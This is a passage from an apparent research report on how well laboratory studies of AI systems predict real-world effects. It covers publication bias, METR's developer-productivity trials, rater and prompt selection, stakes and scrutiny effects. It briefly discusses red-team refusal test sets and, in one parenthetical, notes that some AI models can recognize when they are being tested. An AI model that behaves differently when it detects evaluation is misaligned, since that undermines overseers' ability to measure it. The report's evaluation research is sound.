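Selective publication distorts results most when trials are small. The median academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, and the smallest true effect it had an 80 percent chance of detecting as statistically significant was 6.3 points. By the usual formula, that effect is 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error was about 2.25 points. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 4.4 points in this case. If the true effect is 2 points, such a trial can find a significant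 benefit only by overestimating the effect more than twofold. The median government trial had about 10,000 people per group and could reach significance with an estimate of less than 0.6 points.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result than one with a significant result. They calculate that without this selection, the academic average would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7. Selective publication therefore explains about two-thirds of the difference between the two sets of trials. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. For example, 28 percent of the academic nudges were delivered in person, compared with less than 1 percent of the government ones, and in-person nudges tended to have larger effects.

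Some of the shrinkage at scale is real, however. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, analyzed 123 trials with more than 20 million participants and identified people's baseline motivation and substitution as two reasons why the measured effect of a nudge varies. Substitution can occur if, for example, a clinic's reminder brings in patients who would otherwise have been vaccinated at a pharmacy. The clinic measures a large effect, but few additional people are vaccinated.

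To separate exaggeration from a true lab-field gap, a researcher can repeat the laboratory study with a large sample and publish the result whatever it is. The published difference then splits into two parts:

published laboratory effect − field effect = (published laboratory effect − repeated laboratory effect) + (repeated laboratory effect − field effect)

A field effect can be smaller than the published laboratory effect partly because the published effect was exaggerated. If a laboratory study reports an effect of 10 points, a repeat of the study finds 5, and the field effect is 4, then exaggeration accounts for 5 of the 6 points of difference and the lab-field gap for only 1. List recounts that a large effort to repeat psychology experiments obtained significant results in fewer than 40 percent of cases, with effects about half the original size. In experimental economics, about two-thirds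 of repeats succeeded, again with smaller effects. List adds that a smaller effect among different people or in a different setting does not show that the original was wrong, because the true effect may differ there.

In research on bonuses, most of the apparent gap between laboratory and field results probably came from exaggeration in the published laboratory results. An employer can pay workers a dollar for each unit they produce, or promise them the full bonus and deduct a dollar for each unit they fall short of a target. The pay is the same for any output up to the target, but people who dislike losses may work harder under the second contract. The loss wording raised productivity by an average of 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.02 in field experiments. A statistical correction for missing studies lowers the laboratory figure to 0.02 as well. Such corrections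 are crude, and a new laboratory experiment found an effect of 0.12, so a small gap may remain.

Field researchers leave results unpublished too. If the laboratory and field figures in a comparison are exaggerated to the same degree, they will agree but both be wrong. The equal averages in Mitchell's data therefore do not prove that either is correct.

### Applying the record to AI

The closest precedent for controlled user trials of AI at work is probably work psychology, which also measures how well people perform a job under different conditions. Laboratory results predicted field results best in that subfield, with a correlation of 0.89. Mitchell could not explain why, but he suggests that its researchers may be more careful about realism because their colleagues distrust laboratory studies. If so, the high correlation comes from how those psychologists design their experiments, and an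 AI trial would not match it just by studying work.

Large effects in AI evaluations are also likely to hold up better than small ones, partly for simple statistical reasons. If a trial finds a large benefit from having an AI system at all, the effect will probably have the same direction in deployment. Developers also compare successive versions of a model, and those differences are often small. In the photo-retouching study, for example, raters preferred one system in 54.3 percent of votes. A preference that slight could disappear or reverse among ordinary users more easily than a large one.

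AI trials also have low statistical power, like the academic nudge trials. The human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues asked about had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about half a standard deviation. With 8 to 10 people per group, as in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the effect would have to be well over one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. If researchers publish only statistically significant results, the published effects will be too large.

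Publication bias could also make effects look smaller than they are. A company that sells a productivity tool has a reason to publicize large effects, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer trials that find no dangerous uplift. Small trials can easily miss a real effect, so selectively reporting null results would make a model look safer than it is. Correcting for publication bias in AI therefore requires knowing which result the developer hoped for, or having a complete record of trials like the one the government nudge teams kept.

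Each figure in Mitchell's pairs is typically an average over several studies, which partly cancels out the quirks of individual experiments. A developer often has only one trial when it decides on a release, so its forecast will probably be less accurate than Mitchell's correlations suggest, even if AI research is otherwise just like psychology.

The treatment also changes much faster in AI research. Economists took about 15 years to accumulate their 34 studies of co-workers' productivity, and having a fast colleague was much the same treatment throughout. Developers replace AI models every few months, so few people would still be using a model by the time researchers had run 11 laboratory and 23 field studies of it. Researchers can pool studies of different models instead, but then the average doesn't describe any particular model.

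Replacing a model between the laboratory and field trials can also hide part of the gap between them. Suppose a model saves 20 minutes per task in a laboratory trial, and its successor saves 15 in a later field trial. If the successor would have saved 30 minutes in the laboratory, the true overstatement is twofold, but comparing the two trials suggests an overstatement of only a third. Users also become more skilled. A correction factor from an old model and its first users may therefore not suit a new model, although the ranking of several models tested at the same time might last longer.

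Finally, nearly all of this evidence concerns effects, while some decisions about AI depend on levels. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot may need to know only which is better. But to judge whether a model would enable someone to make a biological weapon, the developer has to know what people can achieve with the model's help, not just how much better they do than a control group. The correlations from psychology don't show whether laboratory studies can predict such levels, and in the Zurich classroom the average level was right only because the errors for different groups of students offset one another.

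## Selection: who takes part and which tasks they bring

Selection can make laboratory forecasts inaccurate in three ways. The pool of potential participants may differ from the eventual users, and the volunteers may differ from the rest of the pool. List's equation includes these two differences as its population and participation terms. The tasks or prompts in a study may also differ from those people bring to the system in ordinary use.

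One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recruited law students for a study of AI in legal work because practicing lawyers' time cost too much. As with the students in the insurer's trial, this could bias the result in either direction. Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. Another interviewee expected little uplift in a complete novice, and more in the same person after six months of learning to use the tools. Some researchers therefore train all participants before the trial, but this makes them less like ordinary users, who mostly get no training.

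Volunteers also introduce selection on gains, in which people join a study, or bring tasks to it, according to what they expect to gain or lose by doing so. METR has run two trials of AI programming tools, and this selection is the main reason it does not trust the results of the later one.

### METR's first trial

Earlier experiments often gave programmers an artificial task. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a very basic web server 56 percent faster than those without. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) instead let 16 programmers bring their own work. All 16 contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR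 paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, recorded their screens and reported how long they had spent.

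Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and METR's estimate adjusts for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting an average cut of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. The developers predicted how long each task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

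Selection probably does not explain the slowdown among these developers. They left seven tasks unfinished when AI was not allowed and six when it was, and AI slowed those who finished every task by 21 percent. The tasks were smaller than usual because METR had asked developers to break up jobs longer than two hours. One developer described them as "sampled from the small end" of normal work. Becker and colleagues could not say whether this made AI look more or less helpful, because small, well-defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts.

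The pool of developers more clearly limits how far the result applies. They knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues caution that people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. The researchers also thought that heavy AI users might have declined to take part, although nobody gave this reason during recruitment. After the trial, one participant said they would be unlikely to join another because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

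### Developers who would not give up AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and the same basic design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

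| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later data suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, though both of the later confidence intervals include zero. But METR (2026) calls these data an unreliable signal of AI's effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Even the comparison between the returning developers and the original 16 may be distorted, because the six who did not return may have been the ones who valued AI most.

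These refusals reverse the usual direction of selection on gains. In List's participation condition, people who expect more from a treatment are more likely to join, provided that they can get it only in the study. Suppose AI adds *G* dollars an hour to the value of a programmer's work, and a trial that allows it for half of her work pays *R* dollars an hour and costs her *C* dollars an hour in inconvenience. If she has no other access to AI, she joins when

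G/2 + R ≥ C,

and a larger *G* makes her more likely to join. If she already uses AI for everything, joining the trial takes it away from half of her work. She then joins only when

R ≥ G/2 + C,

and a larger *G* makes her less likely to join.

The second inequality also shows why pay matters. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. If the inconvenience is negligible, a programmer will join at $150 if AI is worth at most $300 an hour to her, but at $50 only if it is worth at most $100. METR thinks the pay cut contributed to the refusals, but that the main cause was developers' growing expectations of AI. Both changes drive away the same people, so we cannot tell from the results alone how much each contributed.

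The developers who joined also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30 and 50 percent of them told METR that they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI could not correct for this, because it ensures a fair comparison only among the tasks that developers submit.

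### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

In an invented example, a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 60 percent of the time on 30 of them and 5 percent on the other 70. If she withholds the 30 tasks, the trial will show a saving of 5 percent, which is correct for the tasks she submitted. But across all of her work the saving is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 21.5%.

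If she withheld only half of the 30 tasks, the trial would show a saving of 14.7 percent. If each of the 30 tasks instead took three hours without AI, they would make up more than half of her working time and the true saving would be 35.9 percent, but the trial would still show 5 percent if she withheld all of them.

The 30 percent in this example is a share of tasks, whereas METR's 30 to 50 percent is the share of developers who held back any tasks. METR believes only a minority of tasks were missing, which would limit the bias. But nobody knows exactly how many were missing or how much time AI would have saved on them, so the calculation cannot correct METR's estimate.

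Selection on gains also biases a trial only to the extent that people's expectations are right. If the programmer were wrong about her 30 tasks and AI would save just 5 percent on those too, withholding them would not bias the estimate. METR considers its later estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup, which assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI is good at. That assumption is plausible, because developers might be able to tell which tasks AI suits even though those in the first trial were badly wrong about its average effect.

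Some tasks were also lost after random assignment. Several developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR judged these problems to be less severe than the loss of developers and tasks before assignment.

Estimates of AI's benefit also depend on which tasks are counted. Some developers told METR that they took on different kinds of work once they had AI agents. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but if she would never have built it without AI, she has not saved those days. Averaging over everything people now do with AI can therefore overstate the benefit, just as averaging over only the tasks they are willing to do without AI can understate it.

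### Self-reported gains

A survey avoids the refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, estimated how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates for the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

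Working three times as fast saves 67 percent of the time, far more than the 4 and 18 percent in the later trial. The survey covered different people a few months later, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The survey also has its own selection problem, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who get a lot out of AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also misjudge their gains, as the developers in the first trial did by about 40 percentage points.

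METR doubts the largest answers. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The effect of AI on programmers is probably above the trial's estimate and below the survey's, but that range is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

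### Redesigned trials

METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning individual tasks. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely, so more people would probably refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade some of them, at greater cost.

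Another solution is to let everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back tasks because everyone was given the same one. But the pilot measured the advantage of one model over another, not the benefit of having AI at all, and it used a single task that METR had picked.

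The trial in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited only social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. They had less reason to refuse to take part because they were not giving up a tool they relied on. Anthropic gave 400 of them access to its agent, Claude Code, and compared them with a control group. After six months, those with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group.

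However, that figure applies to people who had not chosen to use a coding agent by March 2026. It may be a good forecast of what would happen if a university gave the tool to its remaining non-users, but the effect could be larger for people who adopted it by choice. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use one and found that they produced more research than non-adopters. This comparison does not isolate the tool's effect, because early adopters may be more productive anyway.

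### Who rates the answers

Raters rarely have to give anything up to take part in a study, so they have less reason to refuse than METR's developers had. But raters differ in which answers they like, so a ranking of models can depend on who the raters are.

The largest differences in recent studies are between age groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once, and said which was better. The researchers used these comparisons to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

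Some of these shifts mean little, because many lower-ranked models had almost the same score and a slight change in votes could move one several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, was also first among older participants in both countries. Its rank was less secure among young participants, and the Mistral model beat it among young Americans. A developer who tested only on young people could therefore have picked the wrong model for the general public.

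Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They recruited similar numbers from each demographic group and weighted the results to match the census, but all the participants had signed up to do paid studies online. Weighting may not correct for this, because 70-year-olds who sign up for such studies may have different preferences in chatbots from most people their age.

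Other studies have found smaller differences. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, found that Australian and British raters tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat while Americans favored OpenAI's o3, but the rankings did not change significantly by age or gender. The best and worst models were also usually less than 0.3 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 0.3 means that the better model wins only about 57 percent of the time. Why age mattered so much in one study and not in the other is unclear. People of different ages may agree more about advertising copy than about what makes a good conversation, or the marketing study may have been too small to detect a difference.

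Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models the same way. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged the same pairs of answers from six models. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. They still ranked all six models in the same order. The rankings also matched in a smaller dataset that compared the creators of a test with experts they had recruited.

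This is possible because the disagreements largely cancel out. If experts reverse the crowd's verdict on nine of 100 comparisons between two models, five in favor of one model and four in favor of the other, the final score changes by only one win. Some of the disagreement would also occur between any two small groups of raters, so it does not necessarily reflect a general difference between experts and crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed even with each other on about half of all the pairs in the dataset.

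Jha warns that the matching rankings offer little reassurance. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38 percent chance that they would have swapped places. Models tend to be closer together when a ranking contains more of them. Jha calculates that the chance of a change of pool altering the ranking is 28 percent for six models, 86 percent for ten and more than 99.9 percent for 20. For these figures, Jha assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that the pool affects each one independently, and extrapolates from only six models. Still, the figures suggest that crowdworkers can usually identify the better of two very different models, but that experts may disagree with them about two similar versions of a model.

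The choice of pool matters even more if a developer uses individual ratings instead of an average, for example to check an AI judge (a system that grades answers automatically). Jha tested three AI judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer who checked one of these judges only against crowdworkers would overestimate how well it could stand in for an expert.

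### Whose prompts

The best model also depends on what people ask for. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came first overall but not on every quality users value, such as humor or conciseness, and users' preferences varied considerably by topic. Even with representative raters, a study can therefore pick the wrong model if their prompts cover a different mix of topics than prompts in deployment.

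Suppose model A beats model B on 70 percent of programming questions but only 40 percent of requests for personal advice. A would win 58 percent of comparisons in a study where 60 percent of prompts are about programming and the rest ask for personal advice, but only 46 percent in deployment if programming's share there is 20 percent. A developer that relied on the study would release the model users like less, even though every rating was accurate. It could reweight the results if it knew the mix of prompts in deployment, but before a release it may have to guess that mix.

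Prompts that researchers write can differ greatly from those in users' logs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared 9,089 logged user queries with two public collections of harmful requests that developers use to test whether a model refuses them. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the logged queries. This is partly expected, since most users are not trying to get a model to do harm. The paper acknowledges that the test prompts could be far from ordinary use and still close to what real attackers write. But their narrow range is still a problem, because a model that refuses all of them has been tested on only a few kinds of attack.

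Real users also change their prompts as they go. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined how people used chatbots to write stories in WildChat, a public collection of logged conversations. Users revised and retried prompts and branched off in new directions, and some returned to the same story repeatedly. Story-writing tests mostly use short, fixed prompts, such as the outline of a film. A rater who reads one story per prompt cannot tell how well a model responds to a fifth revision, which may matter more to these users than the quality of the first draft.

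Logged prompts avoid some of these problems but introduce another kind of selection. A few extremely active users wrote many of the story prompts in WildChat, so a random sample of prompts over-represents those users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that prompts also change over time and differ between regions and groups of users. The WildChat prompts in that study date from April 2023 to May 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so a developer testing an agent in late 2026 would learn little from them about the work that people will give it.

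## Stakes: what participants stand to gain or lose

A study with the right participants and tasks can still mislead if the participants have little to lose. A stakes effect is a change in behavior caused by how much a person stands to gain or lose. Its three parts are effort, conflicting self-interest, and serious personal consequences. Suppose a lawyer checks contracts drafted by an AI system. If a researcher pays her for every mistake she finds, she may put more effort into reading them. If the researcher pays her by the contract, she can earn more by approving contracts unread, so her self-interest conflicts with doing the job honestly. In her own practice, missing a clause could also lead to a lawsuit or the loss of her job. Researchers cannot ethically impose consequences like these and can only imitate them with money or a story.

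### When higher pay changes behavior

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. Most often, pay did not change average performance, though it often made responses less scattered. Starting to pay for performance tended to matter more than raising existing performance pay. The sample of studies was informal, and many may have been too small to detect an effect.

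Pay helped most on tasks where extra attention improves the result. In one study, participants tried to remember 28 checks that an accountant might make when auditing a firm. Those paid for each correct item recalled 12.0, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When participants only had to recognize the items on a list, how they were paid made almost no difference.

Paying participants can also make them less accurate. In another study, participants had a simple formula that correctly predicted 70 percent of the time whether a student had won honors. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66 percent right, while those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. Higher stakes could likewise reduce accuracy if they lead users to overrule an AI system that is right more often than they are.

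In tasks with no right answer, real money tends to make people less generous, as in dictator games, and less inclined to give answers that sound good. When researchers asked people whether they would buy a juicer, chocolate or a calculator, 31 percent said yes, but only 9 percent bought one when they had to pay.

Very high stakes can change how people weigh money against fairness. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers in the laboratory, but *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) found that they did so less often when the sums were large. In the experiment, run in Indian villages, the largest sum was a thousand times the smallest. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders still rejected more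 than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one offer in 24 when it was about a year's income. A researcher who had stopped at a month's income, already far beyond most laboratory budgets, would have concluded that people often sacrifice a lot of money to punish unfairness.

Money has much less effect on reasoning errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

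The larger bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on the problems, but it significantly improved performance on only one of the six types, the Cognitive Reflection Test. On these short puzzles, which have a tempting wrong answer, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 percent. The researchers could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the most abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on two of the more intuitive types. The researchers think effort helps people resist a hasty answer but does not give them a method they lack.

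Low stakes therefore distort results most when researchers ask people what they would buy or test whether they will give up money to be fair or look good. They can also make people look worse at tedious work than they would be if mistakes had consequences for them. They matter less for hard reasoning problems and for tasks people already want to do well.

By that standard, higher pay might not have removed many of the critical failures from the protocols that biologists wrote with Mythos Preview. But Camerer and Hogarth point out that experiments measure only short-run effects, with people's skills held fixed. Someone with a strong motive outside a study can take classes, practice or ask for advice, so laboratory results may understate the long-run effect of high stakes.

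### What a rater loses by approving a wrong answer

A patient who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may fall ill, but a rater who approves the same answer usually loses nothing unless the researcher already knows it is wrong. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison. If she spends two minutes glancing at each pair of answers, she earns $30 an hour, and if she spends ten minutes checking them, she earns $6. The researcher can make one comparison in 20 a hidden test with a known answer and fine her for each failure. If she fails a third of the tests when she glances and none when she checks, the fine would have to be $48 for checking to pay as much as glancing. Barring careless raters from future work may be a stronger threat than any fine a researcher could charge.

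Evidence from similar work suggests that the form of pay matters. One review that Camerer and Hogarth discuss found that incentives often improved performance in tasks such as spotting typos. In another review, 41 studies measured output, largely on clerical tasks, and most found that people produced significantly more when they were paid more. Only six studies measured quality, and they found weak effects. Paying raters per comparison may therefore get a developer more ratings without improving their quality. Paying for accuracy should help if a rater has to check a quotation, but less if she has to judge a proof she cannot follow. Developers cannot directly pay for accuracy on a question such as "Which image is better?", which has no known correct answer.

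Careless rating can leave the winning model unchanged. If 60 percent of careful raters prefer model A to model B and 30 percent of all votes are random, A's share falls to 57 percent and it still wins. The ranking can change if careless raters share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

If raters all hand the comparison to the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and recruiting more raters will not average these out. Researchers are unlikely to notice, because a vote contains no text to examine. The chatbot may be a poor substitute even for simple judgments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check which of their participants' responses counted as declining to answer, but dropped the plan because both models were unreliable at it.

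Rewarding independent work does not necessarily stop people from copying an AI system's suggestions. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI system's suggestion and confidence level, and could accept the suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three pay schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80.

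| Pay per image | Suggestions accepted | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for a correct answer | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus for solving images alone cut acceptance of the AI's suggestions from 51 to 13 percent, but accuracy fell slightly. Many participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's suggestion anyway. The rate of such matching answers was 45 percent with the flat bonus and 17 percent with ordinary pay. Some of these matches will have been honest agreement, but participants also said they did it for the bonus. The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where the AI was likely to be wrong. Since the maximum pay was the same throughout, the experiment shows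 the effect of changing what the money rewards but provides little evidence about the effect of larger sums.

### Money and wrong advice

Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult an AI model, but the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last of these three experiments, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

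| Experiment | Correct with AI, no money at stake | Correct with AI, money at stake | Correct without AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 7% | 14% | 27% |

Money made people rely less on the bad advice. In the two experiments where they had to ask for it, the average number of questions on which they did so fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in one and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. But participants with AI and money at stake still did much worse than people without AI. In the second experiment, they declined only 8 percent of the questions, against 41 percent for those without AI. Under the payment rule, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

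In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong advice on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which the large bonus had helped in Nairobi. In their first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment, they added feedback and payment for each item. Participants did better overall, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. The stakes were tiny, however, and the advice was much worse than most people would get in ordinary use.

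### Do higher stakes make people check AI more carefully?

Holstein and colleagues use a simple model to show why they might. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working it out costs her λ in time and effort. If P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI's answer and her own are right, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

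P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose the lawyer would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. If γ and β add up to $10 and her time is worth $2, the last term is 0.2. She should accept any answer with at least a 70 percent chance of being right, so she accepts this one. If γ and β add up to $100, the threshold rises to 88 percent and she does the work herself.

This argument assumes that she bears the gains and losses herself, that checking does not take more time or effort as the stakes rise, and that she thinks she can be more accurate than the AI. Under the rule, she should never overrule an AI she believes is more accurate than she is, however high the stakes. That belief may be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100, those with money at stake averaged 74 with the AI's bad advice and 38 without it. Her extra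 effort also helps only if she can find the mistake.

The fall in requests for bad advice supports the claim that stakes make people more careful. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the fall is not direct evidence of checking. Participants may instead have trusted their own memory more.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against the claim. Participants diagnosed an invented illness from 40 images of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. The low-stakes group read that the illness was mild and had a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and had a £4.50 bonus that would shrink below 90 percent. The high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate, and it accepted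 wrong advice more often. Following every suggestion would have lost participants the whole bonus in the high-stakes group, but only part of it in the low-stakes group.

Only 52 people took part, and Johnson changed the money, the target and the story all at once. The two groups also rated the task equally important, so the second group may not have felt the stakes were much higher. The result is too weak to show that high stakes generally increase reliance on bad advice. But together with the Nairobi experiment, it suggests that higher stakes increase the time people spend more reliably than the number of mistakes they find.

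### The hurried professional

Doctors and lawyers have much more at stake than participants in these experiments, and often much less time. In the example of the lawyer, raising the stakes from $10 to $100 led her to check the AI's answer. If a heavy caseload also makes her time ten times as valuable, λ rises from $2 to $20, the last term returns to 0.2, and she again accepts the answer without checking. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas where large caseloads may have this effect, but they did not test it on professionals.

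Liability could also discourage checking, depending on how blame is assigned. Suppose a mistake costs the lawyer $50 if she followed the AI and $100 if she overruled it. Her own answers are wrong half as often as the AI's, so she expects to lose $10 either way, and if checking takes any effort, she is better off accepting the AI's answer. If her firm blames her equally for both kinds of mistake, liability gives her a reason to check. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy.

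Professionals also have skills that most study participants lack, so their extra effort is more likely to find an error. Over months of use, they may learn where a system fails, but they may also find that it is seldom wrong and stop checking. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice only when it is right, and 20 of those studies used novices.

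Researchers could learn more by giving professionals cases that contain known AI errors and varying both the pay and the number of cases per hour. A trial that gives a doctor ten quiet minutes per case may overstate how much she will check the AI's output on a busy ward, even though far more is at stake there.

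## Scrutiny of the people in the study

Participants in a laboratory evaluation know that a researcher will look at what they do, and this may change how they behave. This change, called a scrutiny effect, produces the awareness term in List's equation for the lab-field gap. (Some AI models can also recognize a test, which is a separate problem.) People often call any scrutiny effect a Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago, but the name covers at least three different things.

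Suppose a nurse is in a trial of an AI system that drafts discharge letters. She may proofread the drafts more closely because someone will see her work (an effect of observation). If she thinks the researchers hope to show that the system works, she may accept more drafts to please them (a demand effect). She may also work more confidently because she expects the system to help (an expectancy effect), whether or not anyone is watching.

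These effects differ in whether they persist in deployment. The demand effect disappears once the hospital has bought the system, because there is no researcher to please. The expectancy effect may remain, because ordinary users also have beliefs about what AI can do. The observation effect depends on whether anyone at the hospital reads the letters.

### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

In 1924, the US National Research Council began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant to test whether better lighting made workers more productive. The workers were women who mostly assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. In the famous account, their output rose after every change to the lighting, even a return to poor light, because they were responding to the attention.

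Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, which nobody had formally analyzed and experts thought no longer existed. They report that the famous patterns were "entirely fictional." The plant changed its lighting only on Mondays. Output rose on those days, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, partly because Saturday output was always very low.

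The slower trends are also misleading. In the first year, output in all three rooms under study rose about 10 percent, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. The next year, the experiments continued in only one room, but output also rose in the other two. It fell in all three the following summer, so the declines were probably seasonal.

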